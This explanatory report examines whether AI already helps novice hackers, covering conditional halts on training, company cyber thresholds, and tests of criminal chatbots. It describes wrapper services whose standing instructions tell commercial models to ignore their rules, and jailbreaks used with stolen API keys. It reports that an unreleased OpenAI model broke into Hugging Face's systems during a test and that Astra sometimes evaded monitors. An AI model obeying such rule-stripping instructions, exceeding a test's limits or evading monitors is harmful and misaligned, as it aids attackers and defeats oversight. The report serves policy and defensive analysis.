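# AI help for novice hackers: the evidence from criminal tools and open-weight models, and what it means for halting frontier training

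## The argument and its terms

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop training more capable AI models once AI meets a stated condition, called the trigger. Under one proposed trigger, developers would have to stop when AI lets people without training carry out cyberattacks they could not have managed otherwise. One objection is that AI met this condition some time ago. Criminals sell chatbots that they advertise as free of restrictions. Anyone can download a capable model and remove most of its tendency to refuse. Hackers also persuade commercial models to help them despite the models' safeguards. If novices already get this kind of help from these sources, then AI has met the condition, training has continued anyway, and the condition is no longer useful for deciding when to stop.

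Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, comes close to this argument. (Mythos is a model with strong hacking abilities to which its developer, Anthropic, restricted access.) Uren regards keeping dangerous models away from criminals as "an unwinnable battle", because free models have nearly caught up. But he is arguing against compulsory guardrails and export bans, not against a halt to training, and getting from one to the other takes several more steps:

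1. Tools that help novices carry out cyberattacks are within anyone's reach.
2. Novices use these tools.
3. Novices achieve more with the tools than without them.
4. This is common.
5. So AI already meets a trigger based on help to novices.
6. A trigger that AI already meets cannot serve to halt further training.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. Prices, downloads and tests of the software show whether the tools are within reach, and the objector has a good deal of evidence of this kind. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes Artex and Cairn, two free programs that run AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act as well as advise. The user names a target and a goal, and the agents plan the attack, look for weaknesses and try ways in. In November 2026 the FBI warned that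 some intrusions with Artex had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring users and banning them both require control over access to the model, which the developer loses once the model is published.

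It is harder to establish who uses the tools. The evidence comes from developers' records of misuse, criminal forums and investigations of particular attacks. Sabin's reporting shows heavy use but doesn't establish that the users are beginners. The security firm Palo Alto Networks traced 25 operations involving Cairn to Chinese-speaking hackers, and CrowdStrike, another security firm, saw a single group aim Artex at more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Both cases could well involve skilled hackers who used the tools to work faster.

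To learn whether AI helps novices achieve more, researchers need to compare novices who have it with novices who don't, ideally in a randomised trial. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a novice who broke into a company with a chatbot's help would have succeeded anyway. To learn how common such attacks are, they need counts of attacks and attackers, or studies of whether beginners on criminal forums rely on AI or ready-made scripts, because a single case gives no rate, however well documented.

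Whether AI already meets the trigger depends on what the trigger's wording means as well as on the facts. The drafters may have meant usable help with any part of an attack, a measurable increase in completed attacks, or severe added damage. The final step of the argument depends on what commitments are for and what a halt could still prevent, so someone could accept every earlier step and still reject this one.

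### Conditional halts, and why hacking is a candidate trigger

A conditional halt is a stricter form of the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) presented in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. In the usual form, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, specified protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or development only if it needs to. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the stricter form, in which development halts when the capability appears and resumes once the protections exist.

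The research organisation METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published company safety policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI acted on one in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its safety policy then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the company paused some training runs later that month. OpenAI did this on its own, not as part of an agreement with other companies, and the threshold did not concern novices.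 *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, describes a system that can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Other proposals would restrict training whether or not novices get help from AI, so the objection does not apply to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit large-scale training outright, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block training runs above a set amount of computation.

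A halt to training also leaves existing models available. Under the simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. Criminals would keep any models they had already downloaded.

Hacking appeals to people who design triggers partly because it meets the criteria for a "tripwire" capability in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). Such a capability should have a plausible route to harm that society would not otherwise face, and the protections against it should be hard enough to need planning in advance. It should be testable, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon. It should also carry a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of more than $100 billion. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 cost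 an estimated $10 billion.

Karnofsky, though, thinks the argument for very high damage is probably weaker for cyber than for some other risks. His two cyber tripwires also don't cover novices. One is AI that raises a middling state hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services, and the other is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new, valuable flaws.

The novice appears in his discussion of chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and even fewer would also want to. An AI adviser as good as a human expert would remove the shortage of expertise. A novice trigger for hacking rests on the same reasoning, which the industry has largely accepted. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, reports that company thresholds have converged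 on two dangers: significant help to people with limited expertise, and attacks that AI carries out from start to finish by itself. How well the reasoning transfers to hacking depends on how much unskilled people could already do, which is rather more in hacking than in weapon-making.

### Novice, uplift and baseline

A novice is a person without the training to carry out an intrusion unaided, and a "low-skilled actor" is a novice attacker. Some company policies concern people with more skill than this. Amazon's cyber threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, and evidence about such people does not settle questions about novices.

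Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the best alternative help available to them. That alternative help (web search, ready-made attack tools, older AI models) is the baseline. For completed attacks the sum is simple:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate with the baseline

The effect of AI help can be zero or negative. A chatbot that gives confident wrong advice, for example, may leave a beginner worse off than a search engine would. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

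Whether AI provides uplift can depend on the baseline. Frontier Model Forum describes trials that compare AI with existing resources such as search engines. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, split 157 people into a half with AI and a half without. Amazon's threshold, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, covers only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". An open-weight model is a publicly available tool, so on a literal reading a good one joins the baseline once it is released, and the next commercial model has to beat it to provide uplift. The spread of free tools would then make the threshold harder to reach, which is awkward for the objection.

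Availability, use, uplift and harm can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 novices a year attack small shops with a ready-made kit. Ten succeed, and each break-in costs the shop $5,000. Then an AI tool goes on sale.

| What happens next | Attempts | Success rate | Average loss per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the tool | 100 | 10% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
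| All 100 use it and do no better | 100 | 10% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| All 100 use it and twice as many succeed, but the ten extra shops restore their files from backups and lose nothing | 100 | 20% | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Nobody does better with it, but it tempts 300 more people to try | 400 | 10% | $5,000 | $200,000 |

The columns follow the model that Anterola and colleagues use, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. In the case of the shops with backups, a trial would show an uplift of ten percentage points even though the damage stays the same. With the 300 newcomers, damage quadruples, but a trial that compared success rates would show no uplift. The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. If a free older model had already raised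 the novices' success rate to 18%, a new tool that raised it to 20% would have an uplift of two points over that model and ten over the kit.

### The attack chain

The attack chain, which security specialists also call the kill chain, is the series of steps in an attack on an organisation, from choosing a target to theft or damage. It usually begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems the target runs and who works there. The attacker then needs a way in, perhaps by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. The first computer seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker tries to gain an administrator's rights and move through the network without setting off alarms. The theft, or the encryption of files for ransom, comes last. The whole attack has 32 steps on one simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence.

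Because every stage has to work, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing a stage once the earlier ones have succeeded. Take a novice who has a 90% chance at each of four stages and a 5% chance at a fifth. The chance of completing the attack is about 3%. AI that makes the four easy stages certain raises this only to 5%, whereas AI that lifts the hard stage to 50% raises it to about 33%. So a model can give a beginner real help, with a convincing email or a working piece of code, and hardly change the number of completed attacks. Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises developers to look for the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers most often get stuck. Entry is a partial exception to the multiplication, since one way in is enough.

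Attackers need much more skill to use some software flaws than others. A known vulnerability is a published flaw, usually with a fix that some owners have not installed. The attacker needs to find one of those owners, and often someone else has already written the code that exploits the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so someone must first discover it, and this has traditionally been work for specialists. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's survey treats AI discovering zero-days as a major warning sign. Novices can attack without zero-days as long as enough people neglect their updates, so a model's success at finding new flaws is weak evidence about what novices do with it.

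### What novices had before AI

Since 1988 hackers have used the insult "script kiddie" for people who attack with programs that others wrote. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that such attackers could not exploit even known vulnerabilities without code from more skilled programmers. They could buy that code, however. WebAttacker and MPack, two kits for infecting the computers of people who visited a booby-trapped website, appeared in 2006. MPack cost $500 to $1,000, including technical support and regular updates, and add-ons for newer flaws cost another $50 to $150. Its users may have infected as many as 160,000 computers, and they did not have to understand the flaws they exploited. Sellers later offered such kits as a service too.

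Criminals could also leave the break-in to someone else. Uren describes SocGholish, a network that spread malware disguised as software updates and gave other criminals access to the victims' computers, often for ransomware. An international police operation disrupted it in June 2026. Such services tend to come back. Bumblebee, a program for delivering malware, returned within five months of a police action in 2024, and the malware DanaBot returned within six.

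The remaining option was to hire a programmer. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls that the two criminals behind the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber paid one to write a script for sorting through leaked passwords. The script gave them more than 100,000 working logins. A baseline that includes this kind of help is well above zero, and an AI tool that only matches it gives no uplift. Yet besides Uber's, the two men had used only one other set of logins by the time of their arrest, leaving 99.997% untouched. Sanabria concludes that there were too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets. If he is right, AI could increase the damage by bringing in more attackers, even if none of them did better than the customers of the old kits.

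## What existing cyber thresholds say about help to novices

AI companies have already written conditions like the one a conditional halt would need. In their safety policies, they describe a level of hacking ability and commit to certain measures if a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to work from detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The companies' thresholds are often vaguer. They can be compared by who gets the help, what baseline it is measured against, which part of an attack it applies to, what the target is, and how much harm results.

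### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations, or by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning targets whose owners have taken some care over security.

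A model is Critical if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened systems that society depends on. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

Neither definition mentions novices, but the same document does under biological and chemical weapons. A model is High in that category if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help they would not have had otherwise. OpenAI measures this against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and it defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in the subject.

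AI might help novices well before it reaches the Critical threshold, which is a reason for the cyber thresholds to mention them. A Critical model without safeguards would presumably help them a great deal, since they would only have to state a goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current wording, makes a similar point about attackers in general. It warns that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work, and the High threshold requires automation. The commentary still expresses fairly little concern about cyber misuse, on the grounds that people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse and that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. That argument is reasonable for commercial models but doesn't work for open-weight ones, because nobody can withdraw them.

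The choice of target also makes the thresholds less relevant to novices. A beginner has the best chance against a target like a small shop that hasn't updated its software for two years, which is not "reasonably hardened".

OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it could plausibly lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, would fall far short. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that attackers could not achieve it at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. OpenAI applies this test to cyber risk as a category rather than to each model, but the baseline still excludes frontier AI, however many people use it.

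OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to addressing help to novices. OpenAI wrote it to comply with a California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The cyber risk it covers is enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Lower barriers presumably let in less skilled people, although the attacks still have to be large and sophisticated. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

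OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers. Tier 1 models provide help equivalent to public resources, and may give attackers material technical help with known methods. Tier 2 repeats most of the High threshold and adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which suggests a gang more than a teenager working alone. Tier 3 is the Critical threshold. A chatbot that explains a published exploit to a beginner would therefore be in Tier 1, the lowest.

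### Google's and Anthropic's policies

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition does not specify an attacker, a stage of attack or a target. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google does specify "low to medium resourced actors", though this describes their means more than their skill. Google also has a lower level for those weapons, which covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for hacking, so a model that let thousands of beginners do moderate damage might not reach any Google threshold.

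Google measures uplift for all its misuse thresholds against a baseline world without generative AI, so a new open-weight model does not make the thresholds any harder to reach. But Google does consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

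Free hacking tools can keep a new model below the threshold in Amazon's policy, which counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already public. Under Google's policy, the model still reaches the threshold, but the availability of those tools may let Google release it with weaker safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

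Anthropic (2026) publishes a running summary of these changes. Up to May 2026, it lists revisions to the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that does AI research, but none to a cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Part of the attack | Target | Harm the company has in mind |
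|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | The whole attack, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified; the model works without human help | As for High | Zero-day exploits, or whole attacks of a new kind | Hardened, including critical systems | As for High |
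| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Small organizations" | Not specified | As for High | As for High | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | No generative AI | Not specified | Not specified | "Severe scale" |

None of these four thresholds mentions novices, which is a little surprising given the Frontier Model Forum's finding that company thresholds have converged on help to people with limited expertise as one of two main dangers. Amazon specifies a skill level, but it is above a novice's. A halt that depended on help to novices would need new wording.

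It would also need stronger consequences. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" only at Critical, and only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires protections against misuse before external release, but not for further development. It can keep training a model that has reached the cyber threshold as long as it judges its security against theft adequate.

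### Three versions of a novice trigger

Anyone who drafts a novice trigger has to decide what AI must do for novices before training stops. The least demanding choice is the *assistance version*, which AI meets when it gives novices usable help with any part of an attack. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving up a password, and gets one no better than a template anyone can find for free. The chatbot has still met the trigger, and so would a search engine that found the template, because both give the teenager usable help with part of an attack.

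A drafter could fix this by counting only help that goes beyond the baseline, as OpenAI does for biological weapons. The teenager's email would then not count, but a slightly better one would, even though it would do little for a teenager stuck at the harder stage of working out what to do with the stolen password.

The *success version* deals with this by looking at completed attacks. AI meets it when novices with AI complete attacks measurably more often than novices at the baseline. The phishing email no longer matters unless it leads to more break-ins. The hard case here is a small improvement. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a practice attack without AI and 12% with it. Whether researchers can measure this depends on how many people they recruit. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number needed in each group is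 roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a rise from 10% to 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. For a rise from 10% to 30% they would need about 60. A trial with 78 people in each group, about the size of the one by Aguirre and colleagues, could reliably detect only a rise to about 27%. So the drafter should state the smallest difference that counts. Otherwise a very large trial could meet the trigger with a trivial effect, and a small one could miss a serious effect.

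The baseline matters even more. If a free open-weight model already helps beginners a lot, a new commercial model can show a large uplift over a baseline without generative AI, like Google's, and almost none over a baseline that includes the free model, like Amazon's. The objector could say that AI has already met the trigger under Google's baseline, but under Amazon's it would be hard to blame the new model for what beginners can do.

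AI meets the *harm version* when its help to novices adds severe damage in the world. It's unclear how to treat many small crimes. If 100,000 novices each used AI to cause $50,000 of damage that they could not have caused otherwise, the total would be $5 billion, but each incident would be far below the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance document. If a drafter counts total damage, AI would meet the trigger with a limit of $1 billion but not with Karnofsky's limit of $10 billion.

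A more basic drawback of the harm version is that people have to suffer the damage before anyone can count it. Google's threshold partly avoids this because it concerns *expected* harm, so the company can act on a forecast. But the forecast needs figures for attempts, success rates and losses, with and without AI. Those figures are hard to get, and a company that wants to keep training has a reason to choose low ones.

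The objection is easiest to make against the assistance version, because it would take very little evidence to show that AI has helped some beginner with some part of an attack. But a free template could nearly satisfy that trigger, so it is a poor reason to stop training, and the companies' own thresholds require much more. To show that AI already meets the success version, the objector needs a comparison with novices who lack AI. For the harm version, the objector also needs evidence of damage.

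### What companies did when models reached a threshold

OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In August, its GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into practice systems to find hidden text. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

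In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. It did not stop training. Its protections included training models to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, and efforts to detect and disrupt misuse. OpenAI reports that it strengthened these protections with each later release.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that the model had the ability, even without direct evidence that it did. This caution is sensible, but it means that declaring a threshold crossed can be weaker evidence of a model's ability than it sounds.

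In April 2026 Anthropic responded to a jump in hacking ability by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

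For two months Anthropic restricted who could use models of this class, but it had not committed to stop building more of them. On 9 June it launched one for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI went further with Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The tests that settled whether Astra was Critical measured what the model could do, and none of those that OpenAI described compared novices with and without it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become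 public, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two zero-days. In other tests, led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Before then, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

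It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI also gave a second reason for slowing down. A different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also links the pause to that incident. Many of the new measures, such as isolating training computers from the internet and monitoring what models do, protect against a model that acts without permission during development. Novices pose a different problem, since they normally can't use a model until someone releases or steals it. Safeguards at release can deal with at least part of that risk without halting training.

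OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so they could fix their vulnerabilities, and compares this with the restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

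Astra's safeguards were stronger than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but incomplete. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and account checks would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

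The episode is the closest of these cases to a conditional halt. OpenAI found a dangerous capability, held back some training, added protections and resumed. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had reached it and judged when the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to justify each such run whether or not the model had reached a cyber threshold.

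## Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminal chatbots are the most visible support for the objector's first premise, that anyone can get tools that help novices attack. They are easy to find and mostly cheap, but it is much less clear what buyers get for their money, or whether any buyers are novices who go on to attack anyone.

WormGPT was the first of these chatbots to become famous, in 2023. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Its creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware, accounts of exploits and phishing templates. That July, the sellers objected to their press coverage on Telegram, writing "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2023). The creator closed the service in August. The sellers of FraudGPT, which appeared at about the same time, promised more, including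 phishing pages, undetectable malware and help with stolen cards.

Copycats then took over the WormGPT name. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's survey of the market at the end of 2025 for the security firm Trend Micro, found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the name, almost certainly with no link to the original. WormGPT 4 went on sale in September 2025. Xanthorox and KawaiiGPT were also available by then. Xanthorox's creator advertised it openly from February 2025 and supported it with a website and video tutorials. KawaiiGPT was free, and Unit 42 could often set it up in under five minutes. Kriminal, MessiahGPT and Luciferus are newer names from 2026.

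Prices have mostly fallen. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic academic study of these services, found that monthly subscriptions cost roughly $65 to $199 in 2023. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. MessiahGPT launched in August 2026 at $8 a month, according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys") (Antipov, 2026). *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) notes that Luciferus costs $35 to $75 a month in its forum advertisement but $22 to $47 on its own website. Xanthorox costs the most, at $300 a month. Even that is less than MPack cost in 2006, although MPack was a finished attack kit, while a chatbot supplies text and code that the buyer still has to put to use.

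Accounts of the market's current state differ a little. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought it had settled around a handful of established sellers. Six months later, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) described it as volatile and full of hype, with many short-lived "scam-of-the-month" services and some useful ones. In both accounts, demand is real and hardly anyone is selling a model of their own.

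### What is behind the brands

Most of these services are wrappers, which pass their users' requests to someone else's commercial AI model. The user types a question into the seller's website, and the seller's server forwards it with standing instructions that tell the model to ignore its rules. The answer comes back under the seller's brand.

The creator of Xanthorox claimed that it ran custom-built models on dedicated servers and used nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested this claim in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* by asking the chatbot for its standing instructions, which it printed without resistance. Many of the instructions told the model to disregard guidelines and moral limits, which a custom-built model would probably not need to be told. The chatbot also identified itself several times as Gemini Pro, a commercial Google model.

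A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google later confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox combined several commercial AI products, including Gemini, with free software. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

Other criminal chatbots also run on AI companies' models. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that KawaiiGPT relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. The news site CyberScoop reported that the security firm Cato Networks had traced one service using the WormGPT name to xAI's Grok and another to a model from the French company Mistral. Researchers at ThreatDown, another security firm, found Grok named in the code of Kriminal's website, and when they asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it answered that it was Grok 4.

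Some criminals buy stolen access to mainstream models instead of a branded criminal chatbot. Often they buy an API key, a code that lets software use a model and charges the key's owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in such keys, which thieves collect from badly secured software. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one seller who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Rapid7 thinks this trade gets too little attention, and says that free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market. The model's usual safeguards still apply when someone uses a stolen key, so the buyer needs a jailbreak for anything the model refuses. Even so, Anthropic (2026) reported in September that a hacktivist had used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims.

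Other sellers adapt an open-weight model. The seller of Luciferus claims a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The evidence about another service is firmer because its source code leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) ("Ordinary neural networks sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI'") reports that the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University found the service ran an open Mistral model with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. They also found that its advertised network scanning and viruses that change form did not exist, and that the model mostly retold public articles about security.

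Some sellers have nothing to sell. Cisco Talos, a security research group, negotiated for access to FraudGPT and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" that would bypass the login page. Several other people told Talos that the seller had cheated them. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a service called BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them.

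### What the 2023 services could do

Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 commercial services. They added 198 free chatbots that people had set up for malicious purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for sharing custom chatbots. Most of the 212 services in their study were therefore never on sale.

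The services whose models the researchers could identify ran on only eight models. The researchers identified these by reading source code and hosting pages, watching network traffic and, in three cases, training a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. Six of the eight came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the free chatbots.

The researchers obtained nine of the commercial services, and gave them and the free chatbots 31 malicious requests taken mostly from the sellers' own advertisements. The quality of the code varied widely. EscapeGPT performed best, with 67% of its answers containing code that compiled, meaning it was at least well-formed enough to run, compared with 5% for XXXGPT. Higher prices did not mean better code. The figure was 22% for BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, and 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Two security professionals checked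 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection by antivirus software, and judged 26 of them malicious.

Code that compiles may still fail against a real target, so the researchers also tested exploits for two known vulnerabilities in VICIdial, a program used by call centres. Of the 50 exploits the services wrote, 22 compiled and none worked. Many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. Seven of 39 programs, including some written for a third flaw, succeeded against an easier target, WebGoat, which is a teaching program with deliberate flaws. A beginner could have used these chatbots to get working code for a textbook exercise, but apparently not a working attack on a particular piece of real software.

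The researchers showed 83 people a mix of genuine messages, phishing written by the services, and phishing that criminals had used before GPT-3.5 came out. The older phishing is close to a baseline for comparison.

| | Recognised as phishing: written by the services | Recognised as phishing: older criminal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 78% | 69% |
| Websites | 73% | 58% |

So the services' phishing fooled fewer people than the phishing criminals already had. The test was somewhat artificial, since it left out senders' addresses and web addresses, and the participants knew they were looking for phishing. They were also suspicious enough to flag well over a third of the genuine emails. But those conditions applied to both kinds of phishing, and it's hard to see why they would have made the older examples more convincing.

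Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in real attacks. None of the malicious programs the services wrote had previously appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing web pages closely resembled what the services wrote. But a language model seldom writes the same program twice, so a search for exact copies would probably miss most of the programs customers had produced.

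All of this data is from 2023, and the models have changed greatly since then. GPT-3.5 could not help these services exploit a known vulnerability in VICIdial, whereas newer models such as Astra are very good at this kind of work. The failed exploits are therefore weak evidence of what a wrapper around a current model could do. The findings about the business have held up better, since sellers still mostly rent other companies' models and misdescribe them.

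### Tests of newer services

Security firms have tested several of the later services, though less systematically. Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox for a program that runs hidden code while avoiding common signs of malware, and for a tool to disguise scripts. Both were effective and well explained. However, Xanthorox was a poor source of information because it had no working internet access or stolen data and did not know about reasonably recent vulnerabilities. The researchers could not test Agentex, an add-on that supposedly turns a request into a finished malicious program, and saw only a demonstration video.

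Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a script to encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer. The chatbot produced a working script and a frightening ransom note. KawaiiGPT produced a phishing email, a script for reaching a second computer on a network, and another for stealing emails. Unit 42 concluded that such tools let even novices run operations that used to require knowledgeable hackers.

The tests don't really support that. Apart from the phishing email, they cover only what an attacker does after getting in. Unit 42 writes that KawaiiGPT lets its user "focus solely on breaching the target system", but for a beginner the breach may well be the hard part. The script for reaching a second computer logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker would first need a working login.

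The people who ran these tests were also specialists, who knew what to ask for and could judge the answer. Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a program to control someone else's computer and received code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, but they still described AI as giving less skilled criminals abilities previously limited to experienced developers.

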